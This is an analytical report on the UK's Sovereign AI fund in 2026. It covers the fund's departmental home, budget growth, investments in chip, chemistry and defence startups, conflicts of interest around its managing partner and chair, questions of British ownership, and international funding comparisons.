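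Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, and Kendall left the government. On 22 July Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments. The Cabinet Office took responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to direct the government's overall approach to AI. The business department became DBIST, with responsibility for science and for helping innovative companies grow.

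The document doesn't mention Sovereign AI, which could belong under either heading. The Cabinet Office is probably in charge, since it has led the announcements of the fund's investments since August. Lord Vallance, who chairs the AI Taskforce, also welcomed one of the investments. But DBIST answers freedom of information requests about the fund, which suggests it holds at least some of the records. It may also employ some of the staff or oversee British Technology Investments, the state-owned company that buys the shares.

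DBIST's name on some of the press releases is weaker evidence. DBIST helped announce the Fractile investment, but the British Business Bank had invested in the same round. DBIST also helped announce an investment in Potential Sciences, a chemistry company of obvious interest to the department's science minister.

One senior official has to account to Parliament for the fund's money, and before July that was the head of DSIT. If the Cabinet Office now decides the fund's policy while DBIST handles its shares, each could refer MPs' questions to the other.

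Burnham moved the Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers for risks to national security, from the Cabinet Office to DBIST. The fund could profit from a foreign takeover that the unit wanted ministers to block, and that conflict would be easier to manage if the fund and the unit were in separate departments.

Kanishka Narayan remained the AI minister, which gave the fund some continuity. The government's language changed more than the fund did. Kendall had talked about Britain as an "AI maker", and from August the government's announcements also described the fund as part of Burnham's "reindustrialisation" of Britain. The government promised good jobs "in every postcode", but the fund hasn't published a regional target, and its next investments included companies based mainly in London and Bristol.

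### How much the fund grew

The fund's home page gave its size as £500 million in October. By 3 December Sovereign AI had changed the figure to "£600M+", and a press report that month put the fund at £640 million. The increase came from the Budget of 28 October, the first by the new Chancellor, John Healey.

Four days earlier, HM Treasury had announced an extra £60 million to help the fund invest directly in companies. That would bring the total to £560 million, which is less than the figure on the home page. But Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, reported that another £60 million would go to the fund's procurement scheme.

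| What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|
| The original budget | £500 million |
| Plus £60 million for investing in companies | £560 million |
| Plus £60 million for government contracts | £620 million |
| The original budget plus the £140 million that the Cabinet Office reported | £640 million |

The last £20 million is probably the rest of the procurement scheme's £80 million increase. The fund's overall budget therefore rose by up to 28%, but only £60 million of the increase was for buying shares, enough for six investments of £10 million. The original budget probably included £218 million for shares, so the fund would now have about £278 million for them.

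The fund was a small part of Healey's Budget package for AI of more than £700 million, according to City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026). The AI Security Institute got £120 million, twice what the fund got to buy shares, and a programme against biological threats got £165 million. Narayan said Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". Yet the biological programme's new laboratory will draw on up to £200 million of support from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in credits to run their models.

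The Treasury also gave the fund a sixth priority sector, physical and industrial AI, which covers robots, autonomous systems, and AI for factories, energy and logistics. Sovereign AI argues that Britain has strong engineering companies, good robotics research and manufacturing districts where companies can use the technology. The sector suits Burnham's industrial policy, and the original list had no obvious place for a company like Wayve. It also puts more pressure on the fund's money. A robotics company has to build and repair machines as well as train models, so £10 million may not last it as long as it would a software company.

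### OLIX and Fractile: chips for running AI

OLIX and Fractile both design chips for inference, which means running trained models. GPUs can do this, but they spend much of their time waiting for data.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If a model has 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte, and a GPU's memory supplies 3.5 trillion bytes a second, reading them all takes 20 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most 50 tokens a second. Each token also needs about two calculations per parameter. If the GPU can do 990 trillion calculations a second, these take only 0.14 milliseconds, and its calculating circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

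Companies that run GPUs get around this by serving many users at once, because one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. This lowers the cost of each answer but doesn't speed it up. Every conversation also needs its own KV cache, the store of intermediate results that Doubleword is trying to shrink, so the memory eventually fills up.

Fractile's approach has been to put memory and calculation on the same chip, so that data has less distance to travel. But very fast memory takes up a lot of space, so a large model may need many chips. Fractile also writes its own software and does research on AI models, because a new chip is of little use if existing models run badly on it.

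OLIX is designing a family of chips, each for a different part of inference. The Cabinet Office compared them to stations on a production line. A natural division would be between reading a question and writing the answer. Reading depends mostly on calculating speed, because a chip can process all the words of a question together, while writing depends mostly on memory. A GPU has to be reasonably good at both.

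Specialisation is risky because a new chip takes years to develop and AI models change faster than that. A chip that suits today's models may run later ones poorly, while a GPU can usually run both. OLIX also has to keep work balanced across its chips. If customers start asking longer questions and wanting shorter answers, some chips will sit idle while others fall behind.

At the start of August, the government announced the fund's investment in OLIX, a two-year-old company. Its founder, James Dacombe, had previously started CoMind, which develops brain-monitoring technology. OLIX had raised $220 million in its Series A earlier in 2026, when Dacombe was 25. Sovereign AI joined a further round at a valuation above $1 billion. The government described the round only as "nine-figure", meaning at least £100 million or $100 million. It didn't name the other investors, though OLIX has a link to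 the former firm of the fund's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman.

Fractile grew even faster. It announced a £165 million Series B in May 2026, a month after the fund opened, and a Series C of more than £500 million on 11 November. CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint invested in the Series C, which valued the company at over £5 billion. Fractile was not among the fund's first four investments, and OLIX was the fifth, so the fund missed the Series B and joined in the Series C. The government had praised Fractile in its June plan, so it can't have overlooked the company.

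### How much public money went into Fractile

The Cabinet Office said that Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank had joined a Fractile funding round worth more than £500 million. That total includes private investors' money, and the Cabinet Office didn't disclose either public investor's share. Its statement doesn't support press coverage suggesting that Fractile had received hundreds of millions of pounds of public money.

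The usual limits suggest a much smaller sum. Sovereign AI normally invests up to £10 million, and the bank's first investment in a company is typically £10 million to £40 million. At the top of both ranges, they would have invested £50 million together, about a tenth of the round, and would own about 1% of Fractile, with four-fifths of that stake belonging to the bank. Either could have made an exception, but for the total to reach even £200 million, the bank would have had to invest nearly five times its usual maximum.

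Fractile also won a government contract in December. Under the first advance market commitment, Fractile, OLIX and a third British company, Lumai, will supply chips worth £146.8 million for the AI Research Resource, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). The contracts are separate from the fund's investments, and the announcement didn't give each company's share. Even if Fractile had received the full amount, its public money, including £50 million of equity, would total just under £200 million.

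These contracts may help the companies more than the fund's investments do. They average £49 million each, nearly five times the fund's usual maximum investment. They also provide an independent test of the chips, because the government requires them to outperform the best existing hardware. The fund's investment in Callosum could also become useful, because the new supercomputer will need software that sends each job to a suitable chip, and DSIT named Callosum as a company that could help.

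The first contracts were due "this summer" under the June plan but came several months late. The government expects them to create 450 jobs. Lumai, a University of Oxford spinout that uses light to do calculations, won its place without an investment from Sovereign AI, so a company doesn't need to be in the fund's portfolio to sell chips to the state.

### Potential Sciences: calculating chemistry

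The investment in Potential Sciences, announced on 5 November, was closer to the fund's stated purpose. The company was raising its seed round and could use free computing time as well as money.

AI models for drug design usually learn from laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive. Hatem Helal, the founder of Potential Sciences, wants to calculate the training data instead. A molecule's electrons largely determine its shape and what it will bind to, and quantum physics describes their behaviour very accurately. A computer can therefore work out the properties of a molecule that nobody has made, and an AI model can learn from millions of such results.

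The calculations are expensive. With coupled cluster, which chemists often call the gold standard, doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the work by about 128. Helal's company has rewritten quantum chemistry software to run on GPUs and says this makes it 100 times as efficient. If that gain applied to coupled cluster, the same money would pay for calculations on molecules almost twice as large, or on 100 times as many molecules of the same size. Having more molecules would be much more useful for training AI, which needs many examples.

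As at Isomorphic, finding a molecule that binds to the right protein is only the start of developing a drug. The Cabinet Office suggested that cheaper calculations could make it worthwhile to look for treatments for rare diseases. That is plausible for the early search, but clinical trials would cost as much as before.

The other investors included Twin Path Ventures, Nauta Capital and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The round was worth at least 10 million, in pounds or dollars, so the fund could have supplied a large part of it with an investment of its usual size. The fund probably had more influence here than at Fractile, where £10 million would have been under 2% of the round. Potential Sciences will also get time on Isambard-AI. Its software is designed for GPUs, so the company could start producing data there without first spending its seed money on computers.

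### Agon and defence

The fund bought shares in two more companies that autumn, Augur and Agon. The Agon deal, announced on 23 November, was the fund's first direct investment alongside NSSIF, the government's older fund for security technology.

Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, founded Agon with Junaid Hussain, who had also co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. Agon's "virtual battlefield" is a simulation for training and testing military AI. For example, a real trial of software that defends a base against drones needs drones, operators and a safe place to fly, and may allow only a few attacks a day. In a simulation, the software can face thousands of attacks in different weather and with its communications jammed, and engineers can repeat the ones it handled badly.

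As with Odyssey's world models, the lessons may not carry over to the real world, and in a war the enemy also changes tactics. Agon could reduce the number of real trials, but the army would still need some before trusting the software with people's lives.

Agon fits the fund's new sector because it works on autonomous systems. It also does some of the testing and assurance work that was missing from the April list. Narayan said it would help produce reliable, responsibly built defence AI.

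Agon raised $100 million in total, so it didn't obviously need two state investors. NSSIF can offer knowledge of defence customers, and Sovereign AI can offer computing time and visas. British Technology Investments buys shares for both, so the two may share a legal owner. In that case the joint investment would combine money from two public budgets in one state-owned company, and Agon would gain less from a second public investor than the announcement implied.

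Constant described Agon's purpose as building defence technology "in Europe, for Europe", and the company has a second office in Berlin. The Cabinet Office instead emphasised British independence. The two aims are compatible as long as Britain and its European allies want the same things, and a larger European market would help Agon grow. They could conflict if Germany became Agon's main customer and wanted the most sensitive work done there.

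## May to December 2026: conflicts of interest and public disclosure

To invest like a venture capital firm, a government has to hire people from the industry. Sovereign AI's managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, and its chair, James Wise, both come from venture capital. Such hires often still have a financial interest in startups they backed earlier. If one of those startups seeks public money, the person negotiating for the taxpayer may gain personally from a deal that is generous to the company, so the fund needs rules on conflicts of interest.

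### How carried interest creates a conflict

Carried interest, the managers' share of a fund's profit, can give investors a financial stake in their old deals for a decade or more. Suppose a firm raises £100 million from pension funds, and its partners are entitled to 20% of any profit. If the firm sells its investments for £200 million, the partners split £20 million, and a partner entitled to a tenth of that gets £2 million. If the investments sell for £90 million, the partners get no carried interest. A partner who leaves usually keeps at least some carried interest in the funds she helped to invest, because the profits may arrive long after she has gone.

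Suppose Ellen leaves to run a state fund. Harbour owns a million shares in Tarn, the imaginary startup, which needs more money. Private investors offer £12 a share, but the state fund agrees to pay £16, which makes Harbour's shares worth £4 million more on paper than at £12. If Harbour later sells at £16 and its fund is in profit overall, the partners share an extra £800,000, of which Ellen gets £80,000. She therefore gains from a higher price, although her job is to get a low one for the taxpayer. Public money can also help Harbour without changing the price, by keeping Tarn in business until another investor turns up.

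The effect is smaller when private investors set the price and have enough money to fill the round. That was probably the case at CuspAI, the materials company, where an investment of Sovereign AI's usual size would have done little to raise the value of the existing shares. The conflict of interest there mainly concerns whether the taxpayer should have bought shares at that price.

### Ashman's appointment

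Sovereign AI (2026) announced in May that Ashman would lead the fund. She had spent a decade investing at LocalGlobe and Latitude, two venture funds run by Phoenix Court, where she backed companies including Tessian and Open Cosmos. She is married to the eldest son of Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and MPs soon asked about political connections.

Siân Berry, a Green MP, asked the government seven questions about the fund, which Parallel Parliament (2026) lists with the replies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the same answer to the four about Ashman's appointment. He said that she was the strongest of more than 60 candidates in a three-month, five-stage competition. Ministers had no part in the choice because this was a Civil Service job. Narayan added that Ashman would stand aside from decisions that might conflict with her personal or financial interests, under arrangements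 agreed with the Permanent Secretary, DSIT's most senior official.

Berry had also asked whether the recruitment followed the Governance Code on Public Appointments. Narayan's answer implies that the code didn't apply, because it is for appointments that ministers make. When another MP asked how the fund had chosen Ashman, Narayan replied on 5 June with the same account of the competition but left out the part about conflicts.

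Sovereign AI gave a little more detail in *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026), a page dated August. The interviewers included civil servants and outside industry experts, and the fund called several of Ashman's former colleagues for references. Despite its title, the page doesn't list any of her interests or name any company whose deals she must avoid.

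All this is reasonable evidence that the job was not a political favour, although it comes entirely from the government. It doesn't rule out conflicts of interest, because an experienced investor will probably have investments, even if chosen fairly.

In October a press report noted, without implying wrongdoing, that Ashman's former firm had backed CuspAI and the chip designer OLIX before Sovereign AI did. Those investments did not prove that Ashman still had a personal interest in either company, since some partners give up carried interest when they leave.

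### The leaked declaration

The Nerve, a news site, sent DBIST a freedom of information request in October asking whether Ashman had investments in AI companies. The department refused because answering would cost too much, but it mistakenly attached her financial disclosure to the email. It later asked the Nerve to delete the documents. Williamson (2026) described the parts of the disclosure that concern companies receiving public money in *Tony Blair's daughter-in-law, who runs Britain’s Sovereign AI fund, stands to profit*.

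According to that report, Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement lists carried interest in 17 investment vehicles set up by LocalGlobe and Latitude. She also declared continuing professional relationships with former colleagues and with founders those funds had backed. The documents also show a direct personal investment in a third company that Sovereign AI supports.

Williamson compared the statement with public filings by CuspAI and OLIX and concluded that three of the 17 carried interests relate to those companies. Phoenix Court first invested in both in 2024 and invested again in their funding rounds in July and August 2026, the same summer that Sovereign AI bought its shares. The match is good evidence that Ashman could gain if the companies do well. The amount is unknown. It could be nothing, because carried interest normally depends on the profit of a whole fund, and losses on other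 investments could cancel out a success at CuspAI.

The disclosure also shows that Ashman had told the department about these interests. But her statement is dated 10 November, months after the CuspAI and OLIX deals, so it doesn't show what she had declared by the time the fund made those investments. Narayan's answer in May suggests that there was an earlier declaration, or at least a detailed conversation.

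Nothing published shows that Ashman took part in either decision. Her general promise to stand aside should have kept her out of both, but the official statements made before the leak don't confirm that it did. Neither Ashman nor the government seems to have issued a separate public reply by 5 December, the day after the article appeared.

### What standing aside can achieve

Standing aside is formally called recusal. If it works properly, Ashman declares her interest before the team starts serious work on a deal. She then receives no papers about it, stays out of the discussion and doesn't vote. Somebody else chairs the investment committee, and the fund keeps a record that an auditor can check.

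This would deal with the most obvious problem, but Ashman also manages the people who would make the decision without her. They may know which companies she has an interest in, and a junior investor might hesitate to recommend rejecting one of them. The fund could reduce this pressure by having the temporary chair report to the Permanent Secretary or to the board of British Technology Investments (BTI), the state-owned company that buys the shares.

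The right scope for recusal is also hard to decide. OLIX competes with Fractile, which Sovereign AI backed in November, so a decision to reject Fractile could have helped OLIX. OLIX also has a share of the government's chip contracts, and the fund was meant to help find chips for the public supercomputers. A strict rule would keep Ashman away from decisions about OLIX's rivals and from advice on the supercomputer chip purchases. Narayan's wording, "real or perceived conflicts", is broad enough to include both, but he didn't say whether it does.

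Under a stricter rule, the fund more often loses the advice of the experienced investor it hired. LocalGlobe and Latitude are heavily invested in AI, so the companies they back and those companies' rivals could make up a large part of the market.

Selling the interest is sometimes a better solution. Matt Clifford, who wrote the plan that led to the fund, sold his shares in the AI company Faculty while he was a government adviser, according to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024). Carried interest is harder to sell, because its value is uncertain and a transfer usually needs the firm's consent. Ashman could instead agree to give up any gain she makes from a company after Sovereign AI invests in it. Or the fund could refuse to back companies in which she has an interest. This would have ruled out CuspAI and OLIX, but both were raising large sums from private investors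 and could probably have managed without the fund's money.

Clifford himself later faced a dispute over recusal. In September he announced that he was joining Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, the public research agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve. Two days later, Clifford decided to resign.

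In his reply to Onwurah, the science minister Chris McDonald (2026) set out the rules for Clifford's remaining weeks. Clifford had to stay out of decisions that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit. ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company and had to report to DBIST every fortnight on how it was applying the rules. Clifford's conflict was more serious than Ashman's in one way, because he was taking a job with a company that ARIA's decisions might affect, while her interests come from past work. But the rules that applied to him are public.

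Another weakness in the arrangements for Ashman is that it isn't publicly known who now checks that she follows them. DSIT's Permanent Secretary agreed them, but the government abolished DSIT on 22 July, two days after CuspAI announced its round. DBIST evidently now holds her declaration, since the department sent it out by mistake. It also isn't publicly known whether the official now responsible for the checks had taken over by the time of the OLIX deal.

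### The chair's other job

Unlike Ashman, Wise got his post directly from ministers. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) lists him as "Sovereign AI Champion", working 10 days a year from 21 November 2025 to 21 November 2026. It isn't clear whether the government has extended that term.

Wise has remained a partner at Balderton, so he can have conflicts over future investments as well as old ones. His specialisms there include AI, and he has been a director or observer on the boards of several Balderton companies, according to Responsible AI UK's profile. Suppose Tarn applies to Sovereign AI and reveals that its new chip works. Balderton might want to buy Tarn's shares before anyone else finds out, or it might own a competitor. Keeping Wise from voting wouldn't solve this. The fund would have to keep Tarn's plans from him, or he would have to stay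 out of Balderton's discussions about Tarn.

The risk is smaller if the chair has no part in approving deals, as Narayan's answers suggest. Still, ministers' direct appointees at DSIT had to declare any personal or close-family interests that might conflict with their public work. The department published Clifford's declaration. It also published one for Ian Hogarth, a partner at the venture firm Plural, when he chaired the AI Safety Institute. It doesn't appear to have published one for Wise.

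### How other investors handle conflicts

Private venture funds have conflicts too, especially when a firm wants its new fund to buy shares in a company that its old fund already owns. The outside investors usually appoint an advisory committee to review such deals. The managers have to explain the deal and its price, and the committee can block it. Many funds also restrict their partners' personal investments in companies the fund might back. The committee has a strong reason to be careful because its members represent the people whose money is at risk. At Sovereign AI, officials and BTI's board do the committee's job for taxpayers, who cannot see the papers.

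The British Business Bank avoids part of the problem by investing mostly through private funds, but its direct investments raise the same difficulty as Sovereign AI's. Company law requires directors of both the bank and BTI to tell their boards about any personal interest in a proposed deal. That duty wouldn't automatically cover a member of Sovereign AI's investment committee who wasn't also a BTI director.

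ARIA is more open than Sovereign AI. It publishes a register of interests for its board and for the programme directors who run its research programmes (ARIA, 2026). Sovereign AI could do the same for its investment committee.

### What outsiders can find out

The fund normally announces each company it backs and the total size of the round, and often names other investors. It withholds the size of its own investments as commercially sensitive. It also doesn't publish the terms of its investments or deals it isn't ready to announce.

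Commercial sensitivity is a much weaker reason for keeping recusals secret. When it announces a deal, the fund could add a sentence saying that Ashman took no part in it. This would reveal nothing about the price and very little about her finances.

Anyone can ask for more information under the Freedom of Information Act. A central government department can refuse if finding the information would cost more than £600, which at the official rate is 24 hours of staff time. It can also refuse if disclosure would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, unless the public interest in disclosure is stronger.

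Anyone who thinks a refusal is wrong can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In December 2025 the ICO let DSIT withhold details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment (ICO, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)*, 2025). A month later it let the National Wealth Fund, another state investor, withhold everything requested about a partnership with a private fund manager (ICO, *National Wealth Fund*, 2026). A request for the price of a recent Sovereign AI deal would probably fail too, although the argument for secrecy weakens as a deal gets older.

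Requests about less sensitive matters have worked better. The New Statesman reported that an organisation called The New Contract used such requests to establish that the government had attached no conditions to the fund's investments.

Some of the withheld figures may also become public through Companies House, the public register that Williamson used. British companies must report new shares there within a month, including the price, and must update their lists of shareholders at least once a year. If Tarn reported selling shares at £4 each and later listed BTI as the owner of 500,000 of them, anyone could calculate that the state had paid £2 million. Such filings will reveal what the fund paid within about a year, unless the company is registered abroad or another body holds the shares on BTI's behalf.

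Auditors can examine the fund without waiting for public disclosure. The National Audit Office has a legal right to see government papers, and the government's internal auditors can check whether the fund follows its own rules. A parliamentary committee can also ask for documents.

The published accounts will take longer. The most recent accounts from DSIT (2026) run to 31 March 2026, about two weeks before the launch. BTI's financial year ends on the same date, and it has nine months to file its accounts (Companies House, *BRITISH TECHNOLOGY INVESTMENTS LIMITED*), so those for the fund's first year are not due until the end of December 2027. They should give a total value for BTI's shareholdings, but they are unlikely to show who stood aside from which deal.

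## How British the backed companies are, and whether the sum is large enough

In July 2026, *Who owns the future?* (Darling, 2026) reported that more than a third of the companies Sovereign AI supported were American-owned. The figure came from freedom of information requests by Darling's organisation, The New Contract, which wants Britain to rely less on American technology companies. By then the fund had announced support for nine companies. Narayan told Parliament in June that it had bought shares in three and offered computing time to six. Three of nine would be exactly a third, so "more than a third" most likely means that four were American-owned.

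Darling doesn't name the four or explain how The New Contract decided who owned each company. Two are easy to identify. Isomorphic Labs belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Odyssey is an American company headquartered in Menlo Park, California, according to Simnett (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and the new tech arms race*. Simnett added that two more of the supported startups, which he didn't name, operated in Britain but belonged to American holding companies. Cosine could be one, because it went through Y Combinator, which usually invests in a parent company registered in the United States or one of a few other countries.

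If these are the four, a company probably counts as American when its ultimate parent is registered in the US. Registration is easy to check, but it doesn't show who would profit from the company's success. Suppose the founders of Tarn, the imaginary startup, set up an American parent company to please an investor in California, who then buys 20% of it. The founders still own 80% and work in Cambridge, but Tarn now counts as American-owned.

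The fund has since bought shares in six more companies. If all six are British-owned, the American share has fallen to about 27%.

### Five tests of a British company

A company's place of registration, headquarters, staff, owners and controllers can be in different countries. The table compares three companies that the fund supports on these points.

| Test | Odyssey | Isomorphic Labs | Ineffable Intelligence |
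|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | United States | Britain | Britain |
| Headquarters | California | London | London |
| Staff | California and London | Mainly London, with offices in Switzerland and the United States | London |
| Ownership | Founders, staff and mostly American investors | Alphabet, with outside investors | Founder and staff, with about 22% for investors in the seed round |
| Control | Probably the founders and main investors | Alphabet | Probably the founder, David Silver |

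Odyssey and Isomorphic are American in almost opposite ways. Odyssey had raised only about $27 million before June 2026, when it sold $310 million of shares at a valuation of $1.45 billion, according to *Odyssey Raises $310M to Build World Models on AWS Trainium* (2026). Its two British founders may therefore still own much of it. Isomorphic has a British founder and does most of its work in London, but Alphabet would collect most of the profit and could move the research elsewhere.

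Ineffable is the most British of the three, although American venture firms led its funding round. The new investors paid $1.1 billion for shares in a company worth $5.1 billion, so everybody else still holds about 78%. A startup can therefore take a lot of foreign money without coming under foreign control, at least in its first round.

The location of a company's staff matters most for jobs and skills, and its ownership matters most for a return to British taxpayers. But registration and control matter more for the danger ministers usually cite, a foreign government cutting off supply. The US Commerce Department was able to restrict Anthropic's models in June because Anthropic is an American company. It could give Odyssey a similar order, and having engineers in London would not exempt the company.

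Sovereign AI uses looser tests. A startup that wants computing time must do substantial research in Britain. Odyssey can meet this test because its co-founder Jeff Hawke and other senior staff work in London. For a grant, Sovereign AI requires only that the lead applicant be registered in Britain. The International Trade Administration, the American government's export agency, promotes the grants to American companies and tells them that foreign partners can take part.

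Odyssey's June round also bears on whether the taxpayer gets anything back for free computing time. In April, Odyssey reportedly gave the fund a right of first refusal over its next round. Amazon, AMD's venture arm and In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of American intelligence agencies, joined the June round. Sovereign AI was not among the investors named, and its later announcements are inconsistent with a purchase of Odyssey shares. It may have declined, or the right may not have covered a round already under negotiation. £10 million would have bought about 0.9% of the company.

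Odyssey also chose Amazon as its preferred cloud provider and committed to training on Amazon's Trainium chips. The time on Isambard-AI may still have been useful, but two months later Odyssey had enough money to buy far more computing than the fund could offer. On the public evidence, the award gained Britain some research activity in London but no shares in Odyssey.

### What could stop a foreign sale

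Suppose the fund owns 6.4% of Tarn, and an American company offers £250 million for the whole business. The fund can vote against the sale, but this probably won't stop it. Venture investors normally insist on a "drag-along" clause, which lets an agreed majority of shareholders force the rest to sell on the same terms. If the threshold is 75% and everyone else accepts, the fund has to sell its stake for £16 million, and Tarn becomes American-owned.

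A bigger stake would give the fund more power. A shareholder with more than 25% of the votes in a British company can block changes to its constitution, and could probably negotiate a say over any sale. But a quarter of OLIX would have cost at least £184 million at its August valuation, which is two-thirds of what the fund probably has for buying shares, and a quarter of Fractile would have cost more than £1.25 billion.

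A contract can give a small shareholder the same power for less money. Tarn could agree not to sell itself or move its headquarters without the fund's consent. Or it could issue the fund a "golden share", a single share with special voting rights. The British government holds golden shares in BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce to restrict foreign control. Investors dislike such terms because a company with fewer possible buyers is worth less. Founders with other offers would probably refuse them.

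Sovereign AI attached no conditions to its investments, according to The New Contract's information requests. Bristows noted that other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country. In October, Canada committed up to C$1.6 billion to the AI company Cohere and got a broader promise that the company would stay Canadian (Potter, 2026, *Ottawa’s $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise to stay*).

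Canada had more bargaining power than Sovereign AI usually does. Cohere said its round could reach $7 billion, so Canada may supply 16% to 23% of it, depending on whether the $7 billion is in American or Canadian dollars. Sovereign AI can't demand much when it supplies 1% of a round. It could ask for more in a seed round, where £10 million might be most of the money. It could also set a milder condition, such as requiring Tarn to repay the value of its free computing time if it moved its research abroad within five years.

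The National Security and Investment Act 2021 would apply to Tarn even if the state owned no shares. A buyer that wants more than 25% of a company in certain sensitive fields must notify the government and wait for approval, or the purchase is legally void. Officials have 30 working days for a first review. If they see a possible risk, ministers can "call in" the deal for a fuller assessment, which takes another 30 working days and sometimes 45 more. Ministers can then clear the sale, block it or set conditions, such as keeping sensitive code in Britain.

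The sensitive fields include AI, but when the rules took effect in January 2022 they covered only some uses of it, such as recognising people and objects, advanced robotics and cyber security. A company that designs drugs might not be covered. Ministers can also call in deals that buyers did not have to report, usually for up to five years after completion. Darling's claim that the lack of conditions left the state "helpless" to prevent a takeover is therefore too strong.

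Still, the Act protects only national security, so ministers could not use it just because Britain would lose jobs, profits or a promising company. The best-known orders have involved Chinese owners. In 2022 the government made the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell most of its stake in a factory in Newport. Blocking an American buyer would be much harder diplomatically, and American buyers are the most likely. Anthropic alone has recently bought at least four startups, including the biotech company Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

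None of these protections does much to stop a company from growing elsewhere. Tarn's founders could move to San Francisco and do all their hiring there without selling a share. In a House of Lords debate on 1 June, a peer asked what would keep growing companies headquartered in Britain. The minister replied that the country would attract them with public computing, government contracts and AI Growth Zones, which are good incentives but don't require a company to stay.

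### Chips, data centres and cloud services

Even a startup with British owners will probably depend on American suppliers. The public supercomputers that the fund offers run on American chips. The government's order for chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai should add some British designs, but those chips are not yet in a working machine.

Private data centres are a separate weakness. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, a project with Nvidia and the British company Nscale that would start with up to 8,000 GPUs and might grow to 31,000, compared with 5,448 in Isambard-AI. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation. Ministers launched Sovereign AI only days later, and the headline of European Business Magazine's *The UK Just Launched a £500m AI Fund* pointed out the awkward timing.

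OpenAI would have decided what ran on those GPUs, so Britain did not lose a sovereign resource when the project was paused. A data centre in Britain would have been easier for British regulators to inspect and harder for Washington to shut down than one in Texas, but it would still have run an American company's models. The episode does show that the fund can't fix Britain's energy prices with £10 million of equity, and those prices affect British AI companies too.

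Britain's dependence on foreign cloud computing is much larger. Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British market, according to Darling, who also cites the competition regulator's estimate that Britain overpays because of restrictive software licensing by at least £500 million a year, the size of the fund's entire original budget. In the Lords debate, the minister said the fund was "not designed to replace foreign cloud providers" and pointed instead to the regulator's planned investigation of Microsoft. If the regulator lowered those charges, British customers could save more than the fund has to spend.

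### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford, whose plan led to the fund, joined Anthropic in September 2026 as managing director of international affairs. The former prime minister Rishi Sunak was already an adviser there. The openDemocracy article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) argued that British startups would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every important politician and official. Darling wrote that Clifford had gained those contacts because he was supposed to be the startups' champion.

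Darling's other objection concerned ARIA, which Clifford chaired. ARIA holds confidential information about young British companies, some of which Anthropic might want to buy. Clifford said he would step down because he did not want the new job to become "a distraction", but would stay on as interim chair for six months. He told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign.

Clifford defended the move, saying Anthropic took seriously people's wish for "real agency" over how AI is used. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, a trade body for British startups, welcomed the appointment and joked that Anthropic was the most British of the major AI laboratories. His reaction is relevant because he represents the kind of company that Darling says will suffer.

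Darling doesn't show that Clifford misused any information, and the fund's companies have the same money and computers as before. But a company with good access to ministers can influence what the government buys, and Clifford's contacts may help Anthropic do so. His move also illustrates that the leading American laboratories can offer talented people more money and more influence over AI than almost any British employer, including the state, and the fund can do little about this.

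### How the sum compares

Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in 2026, about 75 times the fund's enlarged budget of £640 million. But Sovereign AI isn't trying to pay for a rival to Anthropic, and Wise told Tech.eu that investments of the size the fund makes could still change the course of a company. This is plausible for a very young company. Callosum's whole funding round in February came to about £7.5 million, less than the fund's usual maximum investment.

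Private investment in British AI companies, which raised £5.4 billion in 2025, is a closer comparison. If the fund has £278 million for shares and spends it evenly over four years, it will invest about £70 million a year, or 1.3% of the 2025 total. The fund could matter a good deal to 20 or 30 companies, but it can't add much to the overall supply of capital.

Comparisons with other countries are harder because governments spend their AI money on different things. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) examined nine governments and found four broad approaches, including outsourcing the work to companies and building public alternatives. The table therefore compares the fund's share purchases with other equity programmes, and India's broader programme with the whole budget for Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The amounts in pounds are approximate.

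| Programme | What it pays for | Amount | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI, shares only | Small stakes in many AI companies | £278 million | £4 |
| Canada's investment in Cohere | Shares in one AI company | Up to £840 million | £20 |
| EU's Scaleup Europe Fund | Large stakes in deep tech companies | £4.3 billion | £10 |
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | Computing, safety research, company support and other measures | £2 billion | £29 |
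| IndiaAI Mission | Computing, models, data and training | £810 million | Under £1 |

*Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) describes the government's stake as a commercial investment alongside Nvidia, Bell and Germany's Schwarz Group. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) puts the commitment at about US$1.14 billion. Canada may therefore put three times as much into one company as Sovereign AI can spend on shares in all of its companies. This gives Ottawa more influence, but the deal includes no other investments to offset the loss if Cohere fails.

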